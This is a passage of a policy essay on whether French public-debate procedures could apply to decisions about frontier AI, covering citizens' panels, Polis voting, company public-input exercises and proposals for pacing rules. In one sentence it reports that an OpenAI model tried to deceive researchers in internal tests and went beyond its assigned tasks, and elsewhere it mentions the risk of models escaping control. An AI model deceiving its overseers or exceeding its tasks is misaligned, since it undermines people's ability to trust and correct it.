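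On average, each participant voted on about ten of the roughly 500 accepted proposals. People could support both developing AI for medical diagnosis and limiting its environmental impact, without having to choose between them when they conflict. The organisers planned to send the results to the summit's working groups. Unlike a project owner after a CNDP debate, these groups had no duty to explain which ideas they accepted or refused, so the consultation's influence is very hard to trace.

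The Belgian panel involved far fewer people but went deeper. Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024, and its foreign ministry presents the panel as a way for citizens to enrich debates on the EU's direction (FPS Foreign Affairs, 2024). Sixty Belgians met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April. Missions Publiques, a consultancy that had also worked on the French climate convention, helped run the sessions. The ministry asked the members how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brings, and what European governments and companies should focus on for the next five years.

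The members presented nine messages on 25 May 2024. *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that in the first, they wanted AI to help people at work without replacing them. The messages were supposed to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024–2029, which European leaders adopted a month later. But the EU institutions had already agreed on the AI Act, their main law on the subject, in December 2023. In a press release, *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (Press Club Brussels), the presidency acknowledged that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and that law.

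Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, were much harsher. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they argue that the panel served to build support for existing policies, which technology companies had heavily influenced. Most of the more than 40 experts came from research, consulting and business, and the researchers saw no experts from trade unions or critical digital rights groups. When the organisers found the members too negative about AI in the early sessions, they changed the experts for the last session to "re-balance" the discussion. A moderator also cut off a member who asked why a talk on AI and defence had not mentioned Israel.

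The change of experts is the most damaging of these observations because it suggests that the organisers had an answer in mind, though it is less clear that they got it. The visions leaned towards investment and competitiveness, but Petit and Oleart themselves count 14 references to concerns about risk in the members' texts. A simpler problem is that the ministry asked for "visions" instead of recommendations. The French climate convention wrote measures that researchers could later compare with the law, one by one. A general vision is compatible with almost any decision, so nobody can really tell whether the EU followed it.

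Smaller public exercises have had similar trouble finding a decision to influence. *What role for the citizen in the governance of artificial intelligence?* (Reinbold and Galissaire, 2024) describes a citizens' convention in Montpellier that issued eight requirements in March 2024, including independent checks and control over autonomous AI. A city can apply these to the software it buys, but has little power over the companies that train the models. In French-speaking Switzerland, the EPFL AI Center (2025) brought together 40 residents for four days, who drew up 20 proposals. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day assembly in spring 2026. It led to recommendations that included holding a citizens' assembly, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. People at Fouju had similarly used a consultation on a data centre to ask for a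 citizens' convention.

### The company experiments of 2023

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a list of principles that the models learn to apply to their own answers. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft a public version, as Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* recounts. The participants proposed principles and voted on each other's. Researchers turned the most widely accepted ones into a constitution and trained a small model on it. In their tests, this model was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed less social bias.

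When Anthropic released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for the rights of people with disabilities, to its own list. It did not adopt the public constitution as a whole. The effect is small but traceable, because the company stated where the principle came from.

OpenAI paid ten outside teams to try out methods of public input. One team ran Recursive Public, which brought together the British think tank Chatham House, the AI Objectives Institute and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese community that organises online consultations on new laws. In *Recursive Public* (2023), Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues explain that the name refers to the idea that each deliberation should feed into the next, because AI changes too fast for a single debate. They recruited 528 people internationally, 327 young people and 212 people in Taiwan.

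The participants first proposed priorities for governing AI. The team then chose a divisive subject for a second round, asking whether a chatbot should answer differently in different countries when human rights clash with local laws or culture. The team recruited participants through social media, newsletters and personal contacts. In the international group, about half lived in the United Kingdom, about half worked in or around AI, and about 65% were men. The team said it preferred a range of interested people to a representative sample, so its percentages describe only the participants.

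### How Polis finds statements that every group accepts

Both experiments used Polis, an online voting tool. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements written by the organisers or other participants. They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's. This keeps arguments from dominating the discussion, but it also means that nobody has to answer an objection.

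Polis puts the votes in a grid with a row for each person and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as 1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Since few people vote on everything, Polis fills the gaps with the average vote on each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find the patterns of voting on which people differ most, and makes the two strongest the axes of a map. People who vote alike end up close together, and a clustering algorithm uses their positions to divide them into a few groups, so nobody has to declare which group they belong to.

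In a hypothetical vote by 100 people on three statements, 75 give the same answers on licences and release dates, and the other 25 give the opposite answers on both. Polis therefore sorts them into those two groups.

| Statement | Agree in the larger group | Agree in the smaller group | Agree overall | Score across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies should need a licence to train the largest models | 75 of 75 | 0 of 25 | 75% | 0.04 |
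| Companies alone should decide when to release a model | 0 of 75 | 25 of 25 | 25% | 0.01 |
| Companies should publish their safety tests | 56 of 75 | 19 of 25 | 75% | 0.55 |

The score in the last column is the product of each group's estimated probability of agreeing. To estimate that probability, Polis adds one to the number of people in the group who agree, adds two to the number who voted, and divides the first figure by the second. The additions stop a handful of votes from producing a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The statement on safety tests scores 57/77 × 20/27, or about 0.55, and the one on the licence scores 76/77 × 1/27, or about 0.04.

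In an ordinary poll, the licence and the safety tests would look equally popular. The score distinguishes a proposal that three-quarters of each group accepts from one that the majority would impose on the minority. But if only three of the 100 people held a particular view, they would probably not form their own group, and their objections would hardly affect the result.

Devine and colleagues measured consensus more simply, by counting statements with at least 70% agreement. If the 70% was a share of all voters, it could hide a split like the one in the example. On general priorities for AI, 307 of 389 statements met the threshold, but only 2 of 51 did when the young people discussed local culture and universal values. The team concluded that broad agreement on governing AI may break down over narrower decisions. That seems likely, but in Taiwan 43 of 75 statements on much the same subject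 met the threshold, so the difference may also come from who took part.

Participants' answers also depended on how a statement presented the conflict. They voted 195 to 74 against ChatGPT following a country's laws even where these do not respect human rights. But they voted 144 to 106 in favour of AI tools reflecting local traditions in very religious countries. These votes don't settle what a chatbot should do when a religious tradition conflicts with a human right, which anyone writing its rules would need to know.

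The team used language models to summarise the discussions, and researchers checked the results. Such checks matter because, as Weinberg (2026) warns in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, AI summaries tend to make people sound more united than they were. The team sent its findings to OpenAI and recommended linking future deliberations to specific decisions. In vTaiwan's usual process, lawmakers receive the results. OpenAI had made no comparable commitment, but in January 2024 it set up a small team to continue the work on public input.

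### What OpenAI did with people's preferences

OpenAI later extended its work on public input to the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 chatbot requests on subjects where people disagree about the right response, ranked four possible answers to each request, and explained their choice.

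A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's staff and its models turned these differences into proposed changes to the Model Spec. The company adopted some, postponed others and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility.

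This is the strongest documented effect of any exercise in the table, since OpenAI changed a text it uses to guide its products and explained why it refused some proposals. But OpenAI chose the requests, wrote the possible answers and decided which proposals to accept. It also said it was less likely to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the most basic limits on its models were the least open to change.

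The participants also worked alone. One reason OpenAI gave for caution was that participants had judged individual answers without considering wider effects, such as political persuasion aimed at millions of people. That is a fair objection to adopting their preferences directly, but they never had a chance to discuss those effects. OpenAI also did not show them the final proposals to check whether it had understood them correctly. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

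### Deliberative polls on AI agents and state law

A deliberative poll gives people more time to think. Researchers survey a sample of the population, then give participants balanced briefing papers to discuss in small groups and let them question experts. They then repeat the survey. A control group answers the questions without joining the discussions, which helps separate the effect of deliberating from the effect of the news. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which James Fishkin directs, has become the main organiser of such polls on AI.

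The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's most political deliberation on AI concerned the Colorado Consumer AI Act. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's proposals in October 2025, with 340 others in the control groups. The proposals covered AI in work, healthcare and housing, and the duties of the companies that build and use it. Participants therefore had a specific text to discuss, unlike the Belgian panel. But the act covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, not the generative models at the frontier.

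Companies have commissioned more of these polls than governments have. Meta held two forums on chatbots and agents, with about 1,500 people in six countries. A third dealt with AI glasses and other wearable devices, including who should decide where people may use them (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026). The industry-wide forum of November 2025 then brought in Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft alongside Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the most capable public models, were not partners.

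The 503 participants in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users as well as answering questions. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if an agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess.

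A product designer could use these instructions, but Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) names no product that changed as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said the findings underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities. That may be true, but a company could say it after almost any consultation. Stanford planned a larger forum with more companies for 2026.

DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* summarises a speech by Claudia Chwalisz that criticises the AI companies' experiments in general. She welcomes them as a start, but objects that the companies set the agenda, leaving out key questions, and that nothing obliges them to follow the answers. The evidence supports both objections. It also shows that non-binding advice can have some effect, provided that a company says in advance which document it is prepared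 to change.

### The closest approach to frontier risks

The Collective Intelligence Project has continued its work with Global Dialogues, a series of international consultations that include questions about how much power people would give to AI. The project's *Democracy and AI* reports that 28% of participants would let an AI system overrule the authorities or break existing rules when its calculations favoured doing so. It also says that the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, used the results to question their assumptions and plan their evaluations.

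If the organisers' account is right, this exercise has come closer than any of the others to influencing decisions on frontier AI, because a test can reveal a danger that leads a company to delay a model. But the account doesn't identify a test that the public's answers changed or a release that depended on such a test.

### Proposals for a global assembly

Many of the people whom frontier AI will affect live far from the countries that build it, so several groups want a deliberation at the world level. In 2024, Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out five options for the British organisation Connected by Data, after interviews and workshops with specialists:

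| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | Citizens examine what governments and scientists have produced and respond to it | Others have already chosen the subject |
| Independent global assembly on AI | People from around the world deliberate together, outside any one institution | Nobody is obliged to act on the result |
| Distributed dialogues | Organisers hold local discussions in many countries and combine the findings | Local priorities may be hard to combine |
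| Technology-enabled collective intelligence | Large numbers of people contribute through digital tools | Less time for discussion, and people without good access are left out |
| AI as a topic in other deliberations | Assemblies on other subjects also consider AI | AI may get little attention |

The difficulties in the last column follow from the French and AI cases. A review of summits has a known recipient and date, which the Belgian panel partly lacked. An independent assembly could ask whether the world needs a technology at all, as participants in the French nuclear debates wanted to, but it would have to find its own audience. The options can also be combined. For example, Missions Publiques and Stanford announced a plan for local events in more than 100 countries and a global deliberative poll, to begin at the Paris summit.

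Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that more than two dozen organisations support, aims to connect local assemblies to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It published a white paper in July 2026 and, at the end of that month, recommendations for the next UN dialogue. In September, it was still holding workshops to design a toolkit for the local assemblies.

The most direct proposal on frontier AI also came that September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that the companies cannot simply agree to slow down, because the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other would use a slowdown to take the lead.

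The essay compares the race to build AI to a "stag hunt", a problem from game theory. Hunters who work together can catch a stag and eat for days, but if one leaves to catch a hare alone, the stag escapes. Everyone prefers the stag, and a hunter settles for the hare only after losing confidence in the others. If the AI race works the same way, governments need assurance that others will cooperate more than they need coercion. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories could provide evidence that each one is keeping to an agreed pace. But the laboratories appoint those evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of humanity and is independent of both laboratories and governments.

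Their argument depends on whether governments prefer a shared slowdown to being ahead. A government that would rather be ahead will keep racing even if it trusts its rivals and an assembly confirms that they have slowed down. The assembly would also need to be credible in both Washington and Beijing, which may be difficult because someone has to fund it, choose its experts and get permission to recruit members in China.

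## Which frontier AI decisions could be debated this way, and where does the comparison fail?

A French public debate is far too slow for deciding whether to release a single AI model, which a company may do within weeks. It could be used for rules that apply to many releases, including how much risk companies may take, because such rules are meant to last for years. The comparison with the French cases works best for data centres. Companies that train frontier models have no duty to consult the public or reply to it, so the comparison is weakest for decisions about training and release.

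### Who decides in late 2026

Companies mostly decide for themselves when to train and release frontier models. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

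OpenAI had made a similar choice in September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests and had gone beyond its assigned tasks. Both companies were being cautious, but each set its own standard and judged for itself whether it had met that standard.

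The American government has largely endorsed this arrangement. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of control: the company's own safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The public has no role in any of them. The accord creates no legal requirements, though the signatories accept that it might make sense to turn it into law later. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

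In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to design a separate, voluntary framework under which the government can test models before their release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive the model. The framework covers models that pass a threshold in classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass that threshold, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

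The order expressly creates no compulsory licence, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Officials finished the framework by August, and the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October. American agencies usually have to publish a draft of an ordinary regulation and consider the public's comments. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass that process.

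The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding, and it applies to models sold in the EU wherever their developers are based. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. But developers do not need the EU's permission to start a training run or release a model.

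American law may soon change too, since Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and some way of pacing the frontier as a whole. OpenAI also wants to pace development, as *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes.

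### Five decisions to keep apart

Calls to slow AI down or put it under democratic control combine several decisions that differ considerably in who makes them and how long they take.

| Decision | Who decides now | Time available | What must stay secret | Can it be reversed? | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a computing site | The company, with public permits | A year or more | Security details and some contracts | The owner can switch it off, but the farmland is lost | Residents and other users of the grid |
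| Training a model beyond a capability limit | The company | Weeks or months | Weights and training methods | The company can lock the model away, unless someone steals it | Potentially everyone |
| Releasing a model | The company, sometimes after government tests | Weeks | Ways to misuse the model | Yes, if it stays on the company's servers; no, if the company publishes the weights | Users and anyone harmed by misuse |
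| Setting the acceptable level of risk | Companies, within the law | No fixed deadline | Details of dangerous tests | Yes, for later models | Potentially everyone |
| Fixing how models behave | The company | The company can revise its rules at any time | Very little | Yes, in a new version | Users and the people they deal with |

The two forms of release should be considered separately because one is easier to reverse. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it, though it cannot undo harm already done. Once the company publishes the weights, it loses control because people can copy them and run the model themselves, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. In this respect, publishing weights is harder to reverse than burying nuclear waste at Cigéo, where Andra plans to keep the packages retrievable for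 about a century.

The affected public also changes from one decision to the next. The organisers at Fouju could invite residents to a meeting, but no meeting could bring together everyone a released model might harm. Someone could use the model to carry out a cyberattack on a hospital in a country where the company has no customers. French debates have some experience with affected people across a border. In the debate on EDF's plant for recycling slightly radioactive metal at Fessenheim, the CNDP records that people from nearby Germany were particularly concerned about the build-up of pollution in the Rhine plain. But these people lived close to the site, so the organisers knew where to find them.

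### The time test

The Gravelines debate opened on 17 September 2024, and EDF and RTE announced their decision 245 days later, on 20 May 2025. That count excludes preparation, which can take just as long. At Fessenheim, the CNDP chose to hold a debate on 14 February 2024, the first meetings took place in October, and EDF made its decision on 7 July 2025.

The table compares these periods with the intervals that matter in frontier AI. The waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The estimate of the American lead comes from Amodei's essay, as quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

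| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days |
| Government access before release under the American order | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks |
| The wait Amodei proposes to make compulsory before a model can help improve the next one | 60 to 90 days |
| Lead of American frontier models over Chinese ones | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
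| Gravelines, from the first meeting to the owners' decision | 8 months |
| Fessenheim, from the choice of a debate to EDF's decision | Almost 17 months |

A public debate on a single model could still be running when the model's successor is released. Gangwar reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, followed it with GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. If a debate on GPT-6 Astra had opened on launch day and followed the Gravelines timetable, the planned successor would have appeared about a month later, the meetings would have lasted until January 2027, and OpenAI would have replied in May.

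A debate should come before the decision. To finish by early September 2026, this one would have had to start in early January, when OpenAI probably did not yet know what the finished model could do. The project owner's file would therefore have contained mostly forecasts.

The lighter French procedure, prior consultation, is also too slow. Even if the consultation lasted only the minimum of 15 days, the whole process would take three and a half months if the guarantors' report and the owner's reply followed the timetable used at Fouju. That is longer than any of the waiting periods in the table. An owner could reply sooner, but a reply written in a few days would probably not be carefully considered.

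There is easily enough time to debate computing sites. At Fouju, sixteen months passed between the presentation of the project and the start of work, and the consultation was short by the company's choice. There can also be enough time to debate the rules on training and release. If a debate on a federal AI law opened with the new Congress in January 2027 and kept to the Gravelines timetable, lawmakers could reply in September, about sixteen months before the end of their term. If preparation took as long as it did for the Fessenheim debate, the reply would come in mid-2028, which is uncomfortably late but still possible. The rules on how models behave have no natural deadline, and OpenAI's consultation in 2025 showed that a company can ask people about them between releases.

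### Which French case does each decision resemble?

Nuclear waste had a proposed site, an owner with legal duties and a timetable of decades. Nanotechnology had no single site or owner, and products were on sale before the debate began. Frontier AI as a whole looks more like nanotechnology, but some decisions within it do not.

Data centres clearly resemble the nuclear case, because each has a plot of land, an owner that needs permits, and neighbours. But a data centre is only one part of the system people want to discuss. At Fouju, people kept asking what the computing power was for. The CNDP's president, Marc Papinutti, has noticed the same problem with projects to cut industrial emissions, where some consultations cover one component of a larger process and the public finds this complicated.

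A training run has a named owner, as Cigéo does, and the company can still stop it at the outset. Anthropic's 14-day wait slightly resembles Cigéo's pilot phase, since both owners delay routine use of something they have already built. But Andra must satisfy a safety authority and obtain a government decree, while Anthropic designed its own wait and will decide what to do when it ends. Nobody outside the company has a formal opportunity to question whether the world needs the more capable model.

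The decision to release a model is the one most like the nanotechnology case. A new model soon turns up in other companies' products, as nanomaterials did in food and cosmetics, and shoppers may not know it is there. Nobody can take back published weights, just as nobody can collect nanoparticles once they are released. The resemblance is weaker for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because one company controls access and could answer for its decision, whereas seven French ministries shared the responsibility of answering for nanotechnology.

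The debate over EDF's proposed metal-recycling factory at Fessenheim is the best French precedent for discussing acceptable risk. To recycle the metal, EDF needed an exemption from the public health code that would let very slightly radioactive material return to ordinary use. EDF defended this as a sound use of resources, while residents and doctors questioned whether such low doses were harmless. Another option discussed was permanent storage. Participants were also debating how much extra risk a society should accept in return for a benefit. Amodei raises the same question when he writes that, with the right choices, the risks of AI can become "very small". Engineers can estimate those risks, but they have no special authority to decide what level is acceptable.

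This comparison is also limited because some AI risks are harder to estimate. Specialists can measure the radioactivity of a piece of steel, even if they disagree about what a tiny dose does to the body. Estimates of the chance that a future model will escape its developers' control rest on much less evidence. Participants in a public debate on that risk could therefore say what level of risk would be unacceptable, such as a given chance of mass casualties, without being able to tell whether a particular model would exceed it.

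For the rules on how AI models behave, the climate convention is a better guide than the debates on nuclear waste or nanotechnology, because the rules are a text that people can amend line by line. But a company can change its rules faster than a parliament can change a law, and with less public notice.

### The case against the comparison

French public debate procedures depend on the State being able to withhold something the project owner needs. EDF cannot build at Gravelines without French permits, and Google had to consult people near Châteauroux because it wanted power lines. OpenAI and Anthropic can train their models in the United States without asking France for anything. A duty to hold a debate that applied only to Mistral AI would put the one French developer at a disadvantage and would not cover the most capable models. France can influence the conditions for selling models in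 Europe, but mostly through EU law, so a French debate would often advise one of 27 member governments rather than the body that decides.

Competition makes the problem worse. No rival will build two reactors at Gravelines while EDF spends eight months on a debate. An AI developer that stopped work for eight months could lose all of an American lead that Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months at most. Amodei considers a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Work can continue during a debate, but the developer is then more committed by the end than at the start.

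Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, and his company's behaviour weakens it slightly. Anthropic called its six-week delay "very substantial" but accepted it, and OpenAI gave up a model it had planned to sell. Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practice, because recruits and customers reward it and rivals then copy it. So companies can withstand some delay, but the evidence covers only weeks and does not show that they could withstand a delay of most of a year.

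Five associations left the French waste debate in 2005 because of secrecy, but the secrecy around frontier AI goes further. In the American framework, the tests that determine which models it covers are classified, and the government has not published the rest of the framework. The public cannot judge whether a safeguard is adequate if officials may not reveal what a model can do, but revealing it may give attackers instructions.

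The speed of AI progress is perhaps the hardest objection to answer. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* contrasts slow political institutions with AI, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. Over roughly the same four years, France's plan for new reactors went from the first public debate to nearing an investment decision. Rules debated carefully at the start of such a period could be irrelevant by the end.

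### Debating the rules instead of the release

These objections rule out a debate on each model, but they have less force against a debate on standing rules, which would apply to every model that meets certain conditions. Governments and companies are already choosing such rules, and some of the choices are easy to understand. A draft of the American order, dated 22 May, would have given the government 90 days with a model before release. The signed order, issued in early June, gave it 30, according to PPC Land. Choosing between one month and three means weighing caution against speed, and the choice affects every later model.

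The same is true of how long developers must wait before using a new model to help build the next one, and of how much computing power brings a developer under the EU's stricter duties. The European Commission can change that threshold as technology develops, so an official body already exists that could receive the result of a debate. A rule can also remain useful as models change if it refers to what a model can do rather than to a particular product.

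Secrecy is a smaller obstacle here too. People can discuss whether a company may release a model capable of attacking a power grid without knowing how the attack would work, but they need to see the proposed rule. In the CNDP's autumn 2025 debate on RTE's ten-year plan for the electricity grid, people generally understood and accepted the scale of the plan. They disagreed about its assumptions, and the disagreement was greater because the government had not published the energy programme. A debate on the American framework would currently be in a worse position, because participants would not have the framework itself.

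France already debates rules that expire, such as the national waste plan, whose next edition covers 2027–2031. Debating AI rules on a similar cycle would let people correct those that had become outdated, though five years is clearly too long. One or two years would be more realistic, but would leave little time between debates and could exhaust the associations that try to follow them all, as happened at Cigéo.

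The proposals also need to become more definite. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet knows what "pacing" AI means or how anyone would enforce it. He warns that policymakers will later adopt a flawed version unless people work this out now. This is a good reason to start a debate early, but a debate on "pacing the frontier" in general could easily repeat the problem of the nanotechnology debate, in which participants never settled what they were talking about.

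Even with a clear rule, someone must decide whether a given model complies, and companies would regain much of their discretion in making that decision. The criteria for judging Cigéo's pilot phase are still unclear to part of the public. A rule against releasing models that are "too dangerous" would be similarly unclear unless it specified the tests, the results that would stop a release and who may judge those results.

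Someone must also be able to punish a company that breaks the rule. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's comparison between the evaluators inside Anthropic and the officials who supervise banks. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and Karpf does not believe the AI industry can restrain itself without such penalties. The EU can fine developers that breach the AI Act, while the White House accord has no penalties. A public debate could give either set of rules more legitimacy, but it would not make the accord easier to enforce.

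## What would a deliberation on frontier AI look like if it used the French lessons?

Suppose a French government is deciding whether to let companies train AI models beyond a set level of capability, and under what conditions. It consults the public before drafting a bill or taking a position on European rules. The details of this example only illustrate how organisers could apply the French experience. The debate concerns a standing rule for all models, because a debate about a single model could easily outlast the model.

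### A question that allows a "no"

In the example, a model reaches the limit when it could do most of the work of developing a more capable successor without human help. The organisers need to define the limit clearly from the start, because participants in the nanotechnology debate could never find out which products counted as "nano".

Nobody knows exactly what a model can do before training it, so the rule also needs a threshold that officials can check in advance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computing power used for training, which inspectors would verify by tracking AI chips. It acknowledges that new development methods could weaken the scheme. In the example, a company that crosses the computing threshold must therefore test the model during training to see whether it is reaching the capability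 limit. A rule about computing power also makes it easier to argue that the reform affects the environment, a condition French law sets for a national debate.

The panel in the example answers the question "Should the law allow companies to train AI models beyond this limit, and if so, what must they prove first?" Its members can say no, yes under new conditions, or yes under the existing rules. In *Deux conventions citoyennes*, Thoury and Pech (2023) compare the climate and end-of-life conventions, whose governance committees they helped to lead. Like this panel, the end-of-life convention could recommend no change, while the climate convention had a fixed target to meet.

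The wording matters because the *Ordonnance no 2016-1060 du 3 août 2016* (Ministère de l'Environnement, 2016) requires the file on a project to describe only one kind of refusal, the option of not carrying out the project. Here, the government is proposing a rule, so officials could claim that the only alternative is to have no rule. But many participants would want to discuss the option of having no such models.

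### Who asks, who organises and what waits

The prime minister would sponsor the debate and make one minister responsible for it, because the seven ministries behind the nanotechnology debate took more than eighteen months to reply. Sixty deputies or senators could request the debate instead, but a reluctant ministry can hinder it. *Matières et déchets radioactifs* (Dumont, Battesti and colleagues, 2026) reports that energy ministry officials saw little need for the latest debate on the national waste plan. The officials assigned too few people to it and wanted it to end by June 2025, four months before it opened.

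In the example, the CNDP appoints a special commission to run the debate, and the CESE hosts a panel drawn by lot. The CESE has already added 12 people drawn by lot to its own temporary commission on AI. The Sénat found that 22 of the 27 facilitators at each session of the CESE's end-of-life convention came from outside firms, which offered no guarantee of independence beyond the facilitators' own declarations. The facilitators also prepared a first draft of the final report, and many members complained that they had too little part in the writing. To avoid these problems, the CNDP checks the facilitators' interests, and the panel's members write their own opinion.

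The government promises that, from the referral until its reply, it will not table a bill on the subject, settle France's position in Brussels or fund training beyond the limit. The presidents of both houses of Parliament make a similar promise about their agendas, because the Senate's January 2023 vote on nuclear construction destroyed trust in the Penly debate. The government may still act against an immediate danger, but it must explain publicly why it could not wait.

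This promise should also cover closely related decisions. The CNDP (2026) notes that the State published its energy programme on 13 February 2026, three days after the waste debate closed. The programme was a separate decision, but it affects how much waste France will produce, and people had debated the waste without knowing what the programme would contain.

### Evidence from both sides

The responsible minister's staff write the main file, and critics of the AI companies write a counter-analysis for the same volume, as Dessus, Laponche and Marignac did for the first waste debate. The CNDP orders and pays for independent studies, as the 2016 ordinance provides, so the companies do not choose the experts.

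A deliberation on frontier AI needs to commission these studies early. The CNDP did not commission its comparison of secrecy rules abroad until November 2005, when the waste debate was under way. *Accès à l'information sur la sécurité nucléaire* (Marignac, Schneider and Drouet, 2006), which summarises the comparison, came out in April 2006, three months after the debate had ended. The collaboration is still worth copying, because it paired Marignac's agency, WISE-Paris, with a research centre on radiation protection. An AI deliberation could similarly pair someone who tests models for the companies with a critic of the companies' safety claims, and ask them to write down exactly where they disagree.

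### Open meetings and a panel

Anyone may attend the open meetings, which take place in towns near data centres and in universities, hospitals and workplaces. The waste debate of 2025–26 made a similar effort to reach people and attracted 3,840 of them to 58 meetings, according to Dumont and colleagues, more than the debate of 2005–06 attracted. More than 1,000 students registered through 31 institutions, which raised the numbers but probably made the participants younger and better educated than the population.

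The panel has 150 members and meets for 18 days, in six sessions of three days. The Sénat gives 18 days as the average for citizens' assemblies in OECD countries. Charbonnier (2025), in *Les temps de l'enfant*, reports that 133 people needed 21 days to agree on 20 proposals about how children's time is organised. Eighteen days should be enough for one main question and its conditions.

The organisers consider people's attitudes to AI when selecting the panel, so that it does not consist mainly of enthusiasts and worriers. Members vote on each condition separately, because the climate convention's votes on blocks of measures made agreement look greater than it was. The open meetings begin a month before the panel and continue alongside it. Without them, the panel could seem to replace the public, as the Cigéo panel did in 2013.

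### The reply and the follow-up

The prime minister publishes a reasoned reply within three months of the closing report. The 2016 ordinance sets this deadline for projects, plans and programmes, but for a national debate on a reform it only requires the authorities to publish the lessons and what they will do about them, with no deadline. The prime minister therefore has to commit to the three months in the referral letter. The reply shows the panel's text beside the government's for each condition, because after the climate convention the government counted greatly weakened measures as "being implemented".

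The CNDP, which had 235 guarantors at the end of 2025, would appoint two of them to follow the rule. Their work would end at the rule's first review, since there would be no public inquiry to conclude it.

The follow-up also needs a consequence for insufficient answers. There was none when the CNDP found the answers on the reactor programme insufficient. In the example, the government promises that training beyond the limit will receive no public money or priority connection to the grid until the CNDP has found the reply complete. This would not stop a company that needs neither, but it would give the government and some companies a reason to answer properly.

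### Timetable and cost

The process takes about eighteen months.

| Month | Step | French precedent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Referral and promise not to decide | Referral of the waste plan, 3 December 2024 |
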